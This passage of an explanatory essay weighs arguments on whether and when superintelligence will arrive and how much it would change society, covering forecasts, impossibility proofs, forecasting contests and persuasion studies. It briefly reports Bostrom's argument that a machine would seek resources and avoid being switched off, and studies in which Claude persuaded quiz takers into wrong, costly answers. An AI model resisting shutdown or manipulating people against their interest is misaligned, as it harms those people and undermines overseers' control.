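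Thorstad's point about slow steps is harder to answer. In the model with experiments, a fixed supply of chips was enough to make progress slow down rather than accelerate at r = 1.5. His point about performance is also a problem for the self-improvement argument, because a thousandfold increase in research ability need not make an AI a thousand times better at medicine or diplomacy. METR found no bottlenecks at Anthropic, but the company could still buy more chips during the period METR studied. It is too early to tell what would happen if AI progress had to rely on software alone.

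### Within years or later in the century

Much of the disagreement about timing among people who expect superintelligence stems from this question. Kokotajlo discussed it with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026. In his summary, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Patel reports that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance, and Erdil about a 20% chance, of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert.

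Erdil said that he and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep finding much better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, until it made perhaps ten years of progress in six months. In the simple model, this would require r to stay high enough for long enough, even with limited experiments. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in this. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

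Others have recently moved towards Kokotajlo's position. Patel said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind partly because AI had improved so quickly in areas where a computer can check the answers, and he thinks AI research is similar enough for that progress to carry over. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. He was speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026).

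Erdil expects this to happen but is skeptical about how fast. His median date for full automation is 2040, ten years before the median date LEAP's experts gave for AGI if it arrives this century. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between 20% and 50% was not huge, and that either figure was high enough to justify a serious plan.

Their predictions for 2027 are much further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that fold laundry about as fast as a person.

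## Why do some experts say it will never arrive?

Very few experts say that superintelligence will never exist, and several well-known "never" answers rule out something narrower. For its 2008 special report *The Singularity*, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum asked ten scientists and technologists whether a singularity would happen. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing, said "it will never happen" if a singularity means that machines design better machines and become extremely intelligent in a short time. Yet he expected people to build machines more intelligent than humans, perhaps quickly. He ruled out only runaway growth, because it would use up matter, energy and time at an exponential rate.

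For *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), the magazine asked a different panel a similar question about when computers would be as capable as the brain. The table gives the more skeptical answers from both years.

| Panelist | Year | Answer | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Hawkins | 2008 | Never, if it means runaway growth | An intelligence explosion |
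| T. J. Rodgers, chip-company founder | 2008 | Doesn't believe in singularities | A singularity, which he left undefined |
| Steven Pinker, psychologist | 2008 | "Not the slightest reason" to expect one | Nothing for certain |
| Gordon Moore, co-founder of Intel | 2008 | Unlikely, "at least for a long time" | Early arrival |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | 2008 | Perhaps someday, but probably not for a couple of centuries | Arrival this century |
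| Robin Hanson, economist | 2017 | About a century if engineers can copy brains, otherwise two to four | Early arrival |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | 2017 | Well over 100 years | Arrival this century |
| Gary Marcus, psychologist | 2017 | Perhaps 20 to 50 years for human-level reading and reasoning | Arrival before about 2037 |

Only three of the ten people on the 2008 panel expected a singularity within 70 years, according to the Science Fiction Biology blog (2008). But a prediction of a long wait is easy to mistake for a prediction of "never". *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a student project at Stanford, gives Moore's view as "unlikely ever to occur". Moore himself said he didn't know why he was skeptical. His doubts were about hands and bodies, and he accepted that machines might become "intellectually more capable than humans".

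In *When will the technological singularity occur?* (2013), the physicist Christopher Baird wrote that the singularity "will never occur", but he meant an event in which technological advances become "essentially infinite". Someone could agree with him and still expect superintelligence by 2040.

To defend the claim that superintelligence will never arrive, a skeptic needs an argument that rules out every method, no matter how long engineers keep trying. A few people have offered such an argument.

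### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem in logic proves that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

The logician Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules covering basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Call the rules F. Gödel's method produces a sentence G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F proved G, then G would be false, and F would have proved a falsehood. So if F is reliable, G is true and F can't prove it. Lucas's argument then runs roughly as follows:

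1. Suppose a machine that follows F can do all the mathematics a human can.
2. A human can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
3. The machine can't prove G.
4. So the human can do something the machine can't, and the same goes for any other machine.

The problem is in the second step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and a machine that follows F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, a mathematician must know that F is consistent. But rules that captured everything she can do would probably be far too long and complicated for her to check, and she makes mistakes herself. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies incompleteness results to language models, concedes that human reasoning has the same limit if it is also a finite formal system.

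Even if the argument succeeded, it would give little support to the view that superintelligence will never arrive, because a machine that failed to prove G could still be a much better surgeon, physicist and diplomat than anyone alive.

Penrose attributed the supposed difference between human minds and computers to quantum processes in the brain. Engineers might learn to use such processes too. The neuroscientist Christof Koch replied in the 2008 special report that there is no compelling evidence that brains exploit quantum effects, and that the nervous system is poorly suited to preserving them.

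A looser version of this argument does not rely on the theorem. Mind Matters (2020) reports the computer engineer Robert Marks's view that things no one can calculate "cannot be uploaded", and suggests consciousness as an example. That may be true, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the machine is conscious.

### Systems that mathematics can't model

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI researcher, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, make the most developed case for impossibility in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They defend it against the past few years of AI progress in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). Their argument is mathematical and doesn't appeal to souls or anything else outside physics. They argue that a computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. But human intelligence comes from a complex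 system, a living body in a changing natural and social world, and mathematics can only partially model such systems. So, they conclude, no program will ever reproduce what such a system does.

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often has her money multiplied by 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average across all players is about 130 times the starting sum, while this typical player has about half a percent of hers left.

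A machine-learning system faces a similar problem, because its record on past data predicts its future performance only if the future resembles the past. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can ever collect an adequate sample of human life, because it keeps changing.

They also have a good answer to the argument that a computer can in principle simulate any physical system, including the brain. The simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles and of everything around them that affects the brain. Nobody has that information or any prospect of getting it.

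But no AI company is trying to simulate a brain particle by particle. Evolution produced the brain without a model of it, and programmers didn't need to model a grandmaster to build chess engines that beat every grandmaster. A machine might likewise outperform people, as superintelligence requires, without simulating their brains.

The argument about learning also has a gap. When the world changes, past success no longer guarantees future success, but future success is still possible. Doctors in early 2020 had never seen Covid-19, and their brains had been trained entirely on earlier experience, yet they learned to treat it. If a changing world made adequate learning impossible, they would have failed too. Landgrebe and Smith would need to identify something that lets people cope with novelty and that no machine could have, and non-ergodicity alone doesn't show that such a thing exists.

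They also defend their view by arguing that AI's high test scores are misleading. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Memorised answers inflate a model's score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which lowers it. Landgrebe and Smith themselves add in a footnote that language models are "very effective and efficient" at software engineering if people review the output carefully.

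The mathematical results of 2026 largely rebut the objection about memorised answers, since nobody can memorise the solution to an open problem. They do much less to weaken Landgrebe and Smith's main thesis, which has always concerned environments without the fixed rules and checkable answers of mathematics.

### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant that thinking is a form of computation, so a human-level machine is possible in principle. But they say they have proved that nobody can build one in practice by training it on human behavior.

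They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many perfect samples as she likes of situations paired with the things people do in them. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her goal is modest. If people might do any of 10 things in a situation, out of 1,000 possible behaviors, then random guessing gives a human-like answer 1% of the time. Her program only has to beat chance by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations get more complex. In symbols, it must satisfy

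chance of a human-like answer ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where |B_s| is the number of human-like behaviors in situation s, |B| is the number of all possible behaviors, and n measures how long a description the situation needs. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Her method needn't even work every time, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

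The main result, which van Rooij and colleagues call the Ingenia Theorem, is that no method can do this in a feasible amount of time once situations become complex. Like other results of its type, it relies on the standard but unproved assumption that a large class of hard problems has no fast solution.

The proof works by contradiction. It uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which someone receives samples of inputs labelled 0 or 1 and is promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that no fast method can always tell which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. She would know that the first case held if the program beat chance, and the second if it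 didn't. She would then have solved the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so her method can't exist.

From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call today's systems "decoys", which seem human only until somebody tests them rigorously.

Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts the logic of the contradiction but disputes its scope. The samples in the puzzle can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including patterns that cryptographers designed to be unlearnable. Human behavior is highly structured. A person playing chess, for example, nearly always makes a legal move. The proof shows that no method can learn *every* pattern, which computer scientists have known since the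 1980s, but it doesn't show that human behavior is unlearnable.

Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing "human behavior" with "the labels on the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. Every step still works, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, which machines have done well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones. The same mistake would lead someone to conclude that people can't solve newspaper Sudoku puzzles, because computer scientists have proved that solving Sudoku grids of any size is hard in the same technical sense.

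One idea for repairing the proof is that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so human behavior must contain some unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy replies that people carry out such algorithms with pen and paper, and that learning may become easy if the data include the written steps. Learning becomes impossible if the data leave out a secret key, but for an uninteresting reason. A repair would also have to define "human-like" mathematically and deal with inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that suit a learning method to one kind of data. For example, some networks learn easily from photographs because their design already reflects how images are organised.

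Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behavior *is* learnable. But his objection defeats the claim to have proved the opposite.

The theorem by van Rooij and colleagues is also about imitating people, and a superintelligence needn't be human-like. A model that learns mathematics by trying out proofs and checking them isn't sampling human behavior. It could outperform every mathematician without behaving like a person.

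### Is "smarter than humans" a confused idea?

Other skeptics question the concept of superintelligence itself rather than appealing to a theorem. In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so insects, people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, and a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts. Kelly expected many new kinds of machine intelligence, each good at different things, and he thought it meaningless to call any of them "smarter than humans".

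Kelly is right that intelligence has no single scale, but most definitions of superintelligence don't need one. Athletic ability isn't a single quantity either, yet one decathlete can beat another in all ten events. Bostrom's definition likewise compares machines with humans field by field. Kelly's argument is stronger as a prediction that no machine will outperform humans in every field, and AI's abilities are still very uneven.

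François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a different argument the same year in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, which AI Myths quotes at length. He argued that all intelligence is specialised, so a human is good at being human just as an octopus is good at being an octopus. He also thought that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a clever person does today. If brains mattered that much, he argued, people with exceptionally high IQs would have solved the world's great problems by now. He thought our ability to solve problems lies mostly in our shared tools and culture, which have been improving themselves for centuries, and that better brains would just join that process.

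Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a reply that December. He pointed out that humans solve a much more general problem than octopuses do, which is why people, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon. Nothing in our evolutionary past prepared us specifically for spaceflight.

The comparison with high-IQ people is also weak because all human brains have much the same size and design, so we can learn little from them about what a very different mind could do. The gap between people and chimpanzees is more informative. Culture matters a great deal, but it takes a certain sort of brain to use it. A chimpanzee raised in a human home, surrounded by tools and books, still doesn't learn physics.

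Chollet also said that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. METR's investigation at Anthropic is evidence against this, since its researchers attributed most of the recent acceleration there to AI. He may still be right that friction will offset the acceleration. His essay is a reasonable case against a sudden intelligence explosion, but it fails as an argument that superintelligence can't exist.

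### A ceiling just above us

If intelligence has an upper limit, people might already be close to it. Winikoff (2017), an information scientist at the University of Otago, thinks such a limit is quite possible because limits exist elsewhere. A skydiver speeds up at first, but air resistance grows with speed until it balances gravity, and then she falls at a constant speed. Computing has limits too, since there are some problems that no computer can solve and others that no computer can solve efficiently. He says nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible.

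The analogy is a good one, but terminal velocity depends on the air as well as the falling body. A skydiver who falls flat near the ground reaches about 200 kilometers an hour. In 2012 Felix Baumgartner jumped from the edge of space, where the air is very thin, and fell at more than 1,300. There was a limit in both cases, but someone who had watched only ordinary skydivers would have put it far too low. Judging the limit of machine intelligence from human brains could be a similar mistake, because brains developed under tight limits on size and energy that don't apply to machines.

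The limits from computing theory apply to people as much as to computers, so they don't show that human intelligence is close to the highest possible. Nobody can play perfect chess, but the best programs play far better than any human.

*The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* describes another version of the ceiling argument, from the physicist Theodore Modis. He observed that seemingly exponential growth usually follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, likewise attacked the habit of following exponential growth to its "logical conclusion".

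They are right that exponential growth ends, but the early part of an S-curve gives almost no information about where it will level off. In the standard version, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 1% lower than it was at the start, and at 10% it is 10% lower. With noisy data, a ceiling ten times the present level would therefore look much like one a thousand times the present level.

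In mathematics, at least, human ability no longer looks like the upper limit. In September 2026, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations. A low limit is still possible in other fields, such as politics, where more thought may not help much. Even with such a limit, machines could work much faster than people and in much larger numbers.

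### The wrong methods

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus are probably the best-known critics of the idea that language models will lead to human-level AI. LeCun has said repeatedly that machines will one day surpass people in every domain, although people often assume that both men think superintelligence will never arrive. But he argues that a system trained mainly on text doesn't learn how the physical world works, so it can't plan in it reliably. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company to build "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next.

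Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. In IEEE Spectrum's 2017 panel, he said that "current techniques aren't strong enough" for hard problems in language and common sense. But he expected better techniques to follow, perhaps quite different ones, and said "the sky will be the limit" once they did. He guessed that human-level reading and reasoning would take 20 to 50 years, which means between 2037 and 2067, well within this century.

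Both men have spent years promoting alternatives to language models, so their criticism supports "later" or "by another route" rather than "never".

Results in 2026 disproved the claim that these methods could never produce an original piece of difficult reasoning. LeCun's criticism about the physical world holds up better, because a proof doesn't require a machine to predict what will happen when it picks up a glass.

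### A mathematician after the proofs

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Sergiu Klainerman of Princeton University, who works on the stability of black holes, accepts that many of the proofs produced by AI are correct and expects machines to outperform people at more and more tasks. He is still "skeptical of predictions that AGI is around the corner", but he doesn't say that it will never come.

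Klainerman's main argument is that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that inventing concepts is the deeper part. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's idea transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI's work so far has been more like Abel's, because it has applied existing concepts to questions that people had already posed.

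Even the Navier–Stokes result does not impress him. It concerns a fluid under a specially designed external force, which the prize rules allow, and he thinks it teaches us little about real fluids.

He doubts that training can produce new concepts. Developers usually train a model by adjusting it to reduce a "loss function", which measures its errors. He asks what the loss function is "for discovering algebra, calculus, evolution" and many other great ideas. But evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for calculus, and some humans invented calculus anyway. A crude goal can evidently produce abilities that nobody would have guessed from it.

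Klainerman also points out that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out most of the thinking behind them. This is true of their basic training, though he acknowledges that some models now also learn from their own attempts to solve problems.

Klainerman also argues that an AI that kept improving itself without human help would have to solve a problem similar to making a living cell from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can produce many of the cell's components but can't get them to work together and sustain one another. Existing AI systems can already improve parts of their own software, but people set the goals and design the tests.

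METR's findings partly support him, because AI at Anthropic still needed people for the most important parts of training. But superintelligence doesn't require that sort of independence. If people keep supplying the goals and the missing ideas, AI can keep improving, though more slowly.

Klainerman also believes that reality extends beyond the physical world and that the mind explores this larger reality. He compares the brain to a radio, which plays music without being its source. If that is right, a machine might lack something that every human mind has. This would prevent machines from surpassing us only if the work required it, and he has already conceded that machines can do much of the work.

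Klainerman's disagreement with other mathematicians can at least be tested. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible. If AI produces a theory that mathematicians adopt because it explains things they already knew, his main argument will be seriously weakened. Recognizing such a theory could take a long time, though. Galois's main work wasn't published until 1846, 14 years after he died.

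### Prevention

Superintelligence could also be possible but never arrive, because people decide not to build it or lose the ability to do so. None of the technical results of 2026 count against this, and they may have made a deliberate halt more likely. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly accused OpenAI and Anthropic of risking human extinction, and according to Klainerman, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of the most advanced models. Klainerman thinks fears of extinction are exaggerated, but he too wants companies to build useful tools rather than machines meant to surpass people at everything.

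A ban is a much better reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive this century than to believe it never will, because a permanent ban would have to last indefinitely. If a worldwide ban had a 90% chance of surviving each decade, it would have about a 46% chance of lasting until 2100, but only a 4% chance of lasting 300 years. Even with a 99% chance each decade, it would more likely than not fail within a thousand years. Each generation would have to renew the decision, probably while computers became cheaper and the knowledge spread.

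A catastrophe could be a more permanent obstacle. The writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of the singularity, repeated in the 2008 special report that he would be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2030, provided humanity avoided "showstopping catastrophes". A nuclear war or pandemic that permanently ended technological civilisation would prevent superintelligence from ever being built. Someone who thinks such a disaster is likely has reason to say "never", even if they also think engineers could otherwise have succeeded in building it within a decade.

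## How could superintelligence, or something near it, make little difference?

Even if superintelligence arrives, it could change society less, or much more slowly, than its builders expect. Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known argument of this kind, though they claim less than people often think. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so they do expect it to matter, but they think its effects on the economy and society will take decades and that people can keep control of it without a technical breakthrough or drastic new laws. This is their median expectation. They put no probabilities on it and say they don't know what comes afterwards.

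Narayanan and Kapoor also do not predict what a superintelligence would do. They call the concept "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than today's but not superintelligent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that anyone who adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood that view. It allows for models improving at any speed, because the delay they expect comes after the models improve.

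### From a better model to a different society

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to a changed society into four stages, each with its own speed limit.

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Products | A code editor with built-in AI |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software |

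A company can train a better model in months. Turning the model into a product takes longer, because customers need it to work reliably and a high test score doesn't show that it will. People then have to learn to use the product. Changing jobs, laws and sometimes buildings to suit it takes the longest. If a model became twice as capable overnight, a hospital that used it would still have the same rules, staff and insurers the next day.

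The main historical example is the electrification of American factories, which the economist Paul David studied. The computer scientist Cal Newport writes in *On the Dynamo and Email* that around 1900 most factories had one massive steam engine, which turned overhead shafts connected by belts to machines packed close together below. When electric motors became available, owners often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, the belts and the cramped layout. The big gains came from putting a small motor on every machine, because the machines could then stand wherever the work required. But to get those gains, owners had to redesign the building and the workers' jobs.

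Factory electrification took roughly forty years to reach its halfway point, and national productivity growth didn't speed up until then, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. Before then, electricity could even make a factory look less productive, because its owner had paid for electric equipment on top of the old system. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's gains were also slow, coming only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small share of the economy (cited in IMF 2025).

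Part of the forty-year delay was specific to factories. In *We're in 1905*, the data engineer Joe Reis points out that changing software doesn't require demolishing a multi-storey brick building. But he thinks the larger obstacles were incentives, skills and institutional inertia, which still change slowly. The history is a good reason to expect some delay, but not to assume it will again last forty years.

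### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters for society, and that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but tools, knowledge and institutions have made them vastly more powerful. On this view AI is another such tool, so it should be compared with people who use it. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems, with people and organisations still in charge.

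Chess shows how this could fail. For some years after a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a strong player with a program could beat the program alone. Today's programs are so good that a human partner adds practically nothing and may do harm by overruling them. If the same thing happened in business strategy or weapons design, people would have to choose between slowing the machine down and leaving it alone, and competition would push them toward leaving it alone.

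Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess unusual. In many areas that matter more, they think, trained people already perform close to the limit, because the remaining errors come from chance and no amount of intelligence can remove them. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, in two such areas: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interest.

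### AI against human forecasters

When they published this in April 2025, the forecasting half seemed likely to hold. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs contests in which professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the best bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a draw and a negative score means the bots lost.

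| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer contest was too small to establish that humans and bots were tied, though their results were close. The published p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points in each direction, so either side could really be ahead by that much. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Only the best AI forecasters have caught up, and a team of all 274 bots lost badly, with a score of about −12.

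A second comparison uses ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs LEAP. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. On questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

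The superforecasters, however, made their forecasts in 2024. Warren Hatch points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that they answered none of the questions the newer systems face. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment, which the institute itself warns becomes less reliable with time. Hatch has a stake in the result because he works for Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, but his objection is fair. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, where both sides answered the same questions. Hatch replies that Metaculus's professionals are not superforecasters in his company's sense.

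Some AI systems may also be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for some questions, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were given, and none demonstrably beat it. A system that repeats a market price can match excellent human forecasters without being able to replace them, because human traders helped to set the price.

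So Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has narrowly survived. Near parity isn't meaningful outperformance, and their standard was teams of trained people with tools, who are harder to beat than individuals. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that events have already falsified the forecasting and persuasion predictions or soon will. The forecasting prediction hasn't been falsified yet, but it may well be soon, given that the bots closed a gap of 20 points in about a year. If the bots led by several points over two or three more seasons, that would settle the question.

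Some forecasters have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he is not neutral either, but he gives specific reasons. He says an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, the company's system read election results in Amharic from files on the Ethiopian election board's website. He used to think that judgment from experience would keep people ahead, but he now suspects that people rely on judgment partly because they lack time for the analysis.

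AI is weaker at conditional forecasts, the kind that would give it the most power. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains that decision-makers usually need this kind of forecast, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

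### How much is there to foresee?

If AI does pull ahead, its advantage will depend on how predictable the world is. Some physical systems are very hard to predict far ahead, even for a superintelligence. Suppose tiny errors in a weather forecast double every day. Ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand, so measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend useful forecasts by only ten days, and measuring it a million times more precisely would extend them by twenty.

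There may be a similar limit on how well anyone can predict human affairs. Daniel Reeves, who coauthored a 2010 study of prediction markets, argues that people may already be close to it. The markets in his study beat simple statistical models by only 3% for American football and 6% for film takings. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict by using salary caps and draft rules to keep teams even. Geopolitics is easier to predict. Measured by Brier score, the average squared error of probability forecasts, Metaculus's professionals beat constant guesses of 50% by 0.13, compared with 0.04 for the sports markets. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters.

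He also tries to estimate how far AI could surpass human forecasters. On a scale where GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100, he estimates that AI could reach at most 56, 65 or 85, depending on the analogy. The highest figure comes from chess, where programs now beat top players even after giving up the equivalent of more than two pawns. He then imagines an event that will happen but that a prediction market gives a 50% chance. The best possible AI would, on average, put the chance at 54%, 56% or 62%.

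Alexander admits that these are rough guesses, but they are useful because both sides can cite them. A forecaster who gives an event a 62% chance when the market gives it 50% will still often be wrong, and a government with such a forecaster would still make many mistakes. But small advantages add up over many decisions, and casinos get rich on smaller ones. Alexander adds that such an AI would probably also notice dangers that nobody had thought to ask about.

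It is also possible to control a system by reacting to events without predicting them. A pilot can't foresee every gust of wind but lands the plane by correcting for each one. A machine that observes and reacts much faster than people could have a large effect on a system that neither can predict. This seems to me the biggest gap in the argument from unpredictability.

### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is a little less favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers in an online quiz while a persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus, tried to talk them into a right or a wrong answer. Claude succeeded more often than the human persuaders with both right and wrong answers. When it argued for wrong answers,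 quiz takers earned less, so in a small way it got them to act against their own interest.

This test still doesn't refute the prediction. The human persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained salespeople or con artists, and the sums were small. The quiz takers also didn't know they were giving anything up. It is much harder to persuade people who can see what they would be giving up, such as their savings or a company's passwords.

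In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Conversations with the models shifted political opinions, and the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. But people give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy, so we learn little from this about self-interest. Both experiments also used models much weaker than today's. The prediction about persuasion is therefore closer to untested than to confirmed.

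### Experiments, institutions and small steps

Other writers expect a small or slow effect for different reasons. Kevin Kelly, who also doubts that intelligence has a single scale, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that more intelligence is all we need to solve our problems. He argues that nobody can work out how to stop aging just by thinking about the existing data. Someone has to run experiments on cells, animals and people, and wait for the results.

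Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two for thinking and eight for trials. With an AI that thinks instantly, it would still take eight. But better thinking can also reduce the number of trials needed for each successful drug. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If an AI chose candidates so well that half succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, even though no trial finished sooner. Kelly's argument is strong against the idea that superintelligence would cure everything within months, but much weaker over a century, since nine eight-year trials could follow one another before 2100. It also hardly applies to mathematics and software, where AI can check its work immediately.

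The economist Tyler Cowen argues that institutions would limit AI's impact. In his example, if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the supply of new drugs would depend on how fast the regulator approved them. The more productive AI becomes, the more the remaining human steps slow progress. His argument is persuasive for medicine, schools and government, which together make up much of a modern economy. But regulators can change their rules, and they would face great pressure to do so if a thousand promising cures were waiting for approval.

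Robin Hanson, another economist, argues that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements spread across many organisations, so a single AI project is unlikely to pull suddenly ahead of the rest of the world through one great insight. This is a good argument against a sudden takeover, but small improvements can still add up to a large change. A thousand improvements of 1% each multiply performance by about 21,000. That would take ten years if people found a hundred improvements a year, and one year if AI found a thousand. Hanson's own book, *The Age of Em*, describes a future in which copies of human brains make the economy grow far faster than it ever has.

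Steven Pinker, like LeCun, thinks the drive to dominate others comes from evolution and not from intelligence, which is only the ability to achieve goals. The usual reply, which Bostrom set out in 2012, is that more resources would help a machine achieve almost any goal, and that it would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Even if Pinker is right, superintelligence could still transform society, because its owners have ambitions and could tell a perfectly obedient machine to design weapons or replace millions of workers. His argument casts doubt more on the danger of superintelligence than on the size of its effect.

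### Could AI get around the obstacles?

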